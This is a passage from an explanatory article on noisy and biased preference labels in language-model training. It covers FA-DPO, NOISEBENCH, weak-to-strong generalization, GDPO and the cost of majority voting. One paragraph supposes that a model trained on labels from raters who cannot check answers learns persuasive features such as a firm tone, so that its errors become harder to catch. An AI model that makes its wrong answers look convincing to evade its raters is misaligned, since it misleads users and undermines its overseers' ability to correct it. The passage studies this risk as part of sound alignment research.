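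GAPO, the paper's own method, instead shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most lowers each batch's average margin, then measures how much each pair's margin drops. Pairs with the largest drops get the least weight. GAPO's performance declined more gradually than Dr. DPO's, but with 40% length-dependent flips it did no better than DPO. Its weights also identify flipped pairs only roughly. With 20% random flips, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped.

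Luo and colleagues used simulations to measure how far patterned label flips turn a linear preference model away from the true preferences. Flips were more likely on pairs with a high value of some feature unrelated to quality. When the features had skewed distributions, the direction DPO learned was off by 16° at 10% flips, 24° at 20%, 37° at 30% and 58° at 40%, compared with 9° for a fit to the correct labels. DPO's average error across the four flip rates was 34°, against 22° with random flips. RW-DPO reduced the 34° average only to 32°, and no method recovered the direction at 40% flips. When the features followed a bell curve, the pull from the flips canceled out and all the methods behaved as they do with random flips.

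They also describe a worst case, in which the flipped pairs are exactly those where the true preferences disagree with some other consistent set of preferences. The labels then match that other set, apart from the ordinary randomness of people's choices. DPO learns that set, and RW-DPO stays close to it because it starts from the DPO solution. Their experiments on a language model used only random flips, so RW-DPO's steady win rates there are not evidence that it can handle a shared bias.

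### Modeling when raters err

If errors depend on features of the pair, a method could estimate where they are likely. FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair $i$ its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ and fits it along with the language model:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\omega\cdot h_i + \omega_0), \qquad L_i = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m_i) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\big]$$

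The features $h_i$ describe the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the model assigns them, and how far DPO has moved those probabilities. The numbers $\omega$ and $\omega_0$ are learned. Suppose the model gives a recorded label a probability of 30%. Under DPO, the pair pulls the model toward that label with strength 0.70. Under FA-DPO, the pull is 0.49 if the estimated flip probability is 10%, zero if it is 50%, and −0.20 if it is 80%. The negative value means that the pair pushes the model away from the recorded label.

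FA-DPO performed much better than DPO with simulated flips. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% lowered DPO's accuracy on clean pairs from 73.9% to 65.0%, while FA-DPO's stayed at about 79%. At 40%, FA-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with the starting model and DPO won 56.1%.

The test suited FA-DPO, though, because the simulated flips came from a logistic model of each pair's features, the same form of model that FA-DPO fits. When a Pythia model was trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate at 67%.

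FA-DPO also can't directly represent the length bias in the 1,000-pair example. Its flip model uses features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so they capture how much the responses differ in length but not whether the label favors the longer one. The model can learn that raters err more often when the lengths are very different, but not that they err toward the longer response.

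If 90% of labels favor the longer response, people may really like longer responses, or raters may often choose them by mistake, and both explanations can fit the labels equally well. FA-DPO's guarantee of learning the true preferences assumes an accurate flip model, while the guarantee for fitting the flip model assumes that the preferences are already accurate. Choosing between the two explanations therefore requires evidence from outside the labels.

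### Real errors in a simpler task

Simulated flips don't show how real mistakes behave. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied real mistakes in the same task that Tänzer and colleagues had used, which is to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They collected six sets of real labels for the same 5,885 sentences, made by experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model, and compared each set with a carefully corrected version. For each set, they also simulated labels that confused the categories at the same rates.

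The crowd's real mistakes were more plausible than the simulated ones. In one sentence, the crowd labeled "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation gave that label to "Grand Prix".

Merdjanovska and colleagues trained a pretrained language model on each set for 100 epochs. With simulated errors, the model's early predictions matched the correct labels better than the noisy ones, and it fitted the errors later. With real errors, its predictions matched the noisy labels better from the start. They call this immediate memorization, but the experiment doesn't distinguish counterfactual memorization from learning mistakes that many sentences share.

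The results on new text suggest that the model both memorizes individual errors and learns mistaken rules. In the two sets with the fewest errors, it labeled unfamiliar names about as well as names whose training labels had been correct, so the damage seems limited to the mislabeled names. In the sets with more errors, it also did worse on unfamiliar names, as it would if it had learned a mistaken rule.

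Early stopping hardly helped. The F1 score, which falls when a model misses names or marks false ones, averaged 74.4 across the six noisy sets after ordinary training. Picking the best epoch using the true test labels, which no developer could do in practice, raised the average only to 75.1. Training only on sentences without errors raised it to 84.7.

Training on expert labels with a 5.5% error rate lowered the score from 94.0 to 89.8, while simulated errors at a rate of 5.9% lowered it only to 93.7. Real errors weren't always more harmful, since the simulated version of one rule-based set did more damage than the original. Labeling names in news text is very different from labeling preference pairs, but the comparison shows how much tests with randomly flipped labels can understate the harm from real errors.

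### Mistakes on tasks beyond the rater

Raters also make mistakes because they can't judge the answer. These errors are concentrated in hard tasks, and people who lack the same knowledge are likely to make similar ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on its labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one closed:

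$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. The student is the large model, and the ceiling is its accuracy when it trains on correct labels. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 50%.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language classification tasks, but students trained as reward models on the comparisons OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward model usually recovered only about 10%.

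The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. If a student always gave the right answer, it would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The students agreed more often than that, so they must have shared some of the errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single epoch, when no example had yet come up twice. Burns and colleagues point out that this decline doesn't require overfitting to any particular example. The student could be learning what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes.

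Stopping training when performance on the true labels peaked raised the PGR of reward models by about 5 points. On the classification tasks, the gain was 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels. So about two thirds of the 15-point gain depended on having correct labels to decide when to stop.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to fit them. Adding a loss term that rewarded students for confidence in their own predictions also reduced the copying of errors. For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, it raised the median PGR on the classification tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like the early-learning regularization of Liu and colleagues, the loss term relies on the model's own predictions being better than the labels.

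People may be easier for a model to imitate than small models are. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well because they learn from so much human text, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had no existing features for predicting a small model's errors. The experiments may therefore understate how readily a model learns its raters' mistakes.

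*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, a strong model stopped early can fit all the correctly labeled examples and outperform its supervisor. The proof doesn't cover longer training, and in the paper's experiments accuracy often declined after that point, sometimes to below the supervisor's. In another setting, with less data, early stopping was not strictly necessary.

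Filtering out wrong labels can also leave a poorer set of questions, and the strong model then does badly on hard ones. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found this with math problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Suppose a supervisor correctly answers 95% of 800 easy questions and 40% of 200 hard ones. Even a perfect filter would cut the share of hard questions from 20% to under 10%. Shi and colleagues therefore improve the questions as well as the labels.

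Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it is. Suppose 70% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.85 in favor of the wrong answer, even if every rater is sincere. Training on these labels rewards persuasive features such as a firm tone or an impressive-looking derivation, and a model can learn to use them in other wrong answers. Reinforcement learning could make this worse because it searches for the responses that score highest. The model would then make mistakes that raters are less likely to catch, so the next round of labels would contain more errors.

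### Disagreement that looks like error

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A and 20% sincerely prefer response B. Their labels look the same as those on a pair where everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels flip at random. The best margin is 1.39 in favor of A in both cases, so every label for B has a margin of −1.39 and a high loss.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied DPO training on mixed opinions. They built dialogues from survey questions about global issues and matched the preferred answers to the spread of opinion in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. They tracked the margins of test pairs whose chosen response expressed either the most common or the least common opinion. In GPT-2 Large and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the margins grew during training for the most common opinions but stayed negative and kept falling for the least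 common ones.

Yao and colleagues' result implies that a loss-based filter would remove minority opinions first, though they did not filter any data themselves. In the example of A and B, the filter would delete every label for B. The remaining labels would be unanimous, hiding the disagreement, and nothing in them would stop the margin in favor of A from growing without limit.

Their own method, GDPO, avoids setting the two groups against each other. The model first predicts a belief $b$, such as how strongly someone agrees with a statement, and then writes a response $y$ that fits it:

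$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_b p(y\mid b,x)\,p(b\mid x)$$

One part of the GDPO loss trains the model to predict each belief in proportion to its actual share of the group. The other applies DPO to responses given a particular belief, so labels from people with different beliefs no longer conflict. The gap between the predicted and actual shares widened during DPO training and narrowed during GDPO training.

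GDPO requires data on which belief lies behind each preference, and ordinary preference datasets don't record that. It also suits opinions better than facts. If a fifth of the raters held a false belief about a medicine, a model trained to match their share would repeat the false claim in a fifth of its answers.

### What better labels cost

Collecting several labels per pair helps with some kinds of error but not others. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong.

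| Labels per pair | Each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently | 70% of raters fall for the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% |
| 5 | 6% | 84% |
| 9 | 2% | 90% |

Majority voting among annotators removes independent mistakes, but at three or more times the labeling cost. It also makes shared mistakes more common and more certain in appearance. Recording the vote split instead of only the winning label keeps more information, since a label that wins 5 to 4 is more doubtful than one that wins 9 to 0.

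In the crowd labels studied by Merdjanovska and colleagues, a majority vote left an error rate of 36.6%. Taking the correct label whenever at least one worker had given it would have cut this to 15.3%, so many correct labels were outvoted. No worker had given the correct label in the remaining cases, so voting could not have fixed them.

Experts made far fewer errors, but their time is expensive, so it matters which pairs they check. In the 1,000-pair example with a length bias, an expert who reviewed the 100 pairs with the highest loss would find no mistakes. A random sample of 200 pairs would contain about 40 mistakes. The expert could also see the pattern, because all 40 would be among the roughly 60 sampled pairs in which the shorter response was better. Developers could then check more pairs of that kind.

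Checked labels are also useful for training. When Merdjanovska and colleagues continued training on a small set of clean data, the average score on the six noisy sets rose from 74.4 to 80.8, a much larger gain than perfect early stopping achieved. This remedy can't be used for tasks that no available expert can judge.

Information about raters can help separate disagreement from error. Suppose one rater labels 10 pairs on which most people agree, and opposes the majority on at least eight. If each label had an independent 20% chance of going against the majority, this would happen to about one rater in 13,000. The rater almost certainly has a different view or has misread the instructions, and a short follow-up question could show which is true. Checking for such patterns requires enough labels from each person and a record of who gave them. Keeping that record raises privacy concerns, especially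 in small groups whose members are easy to identify.
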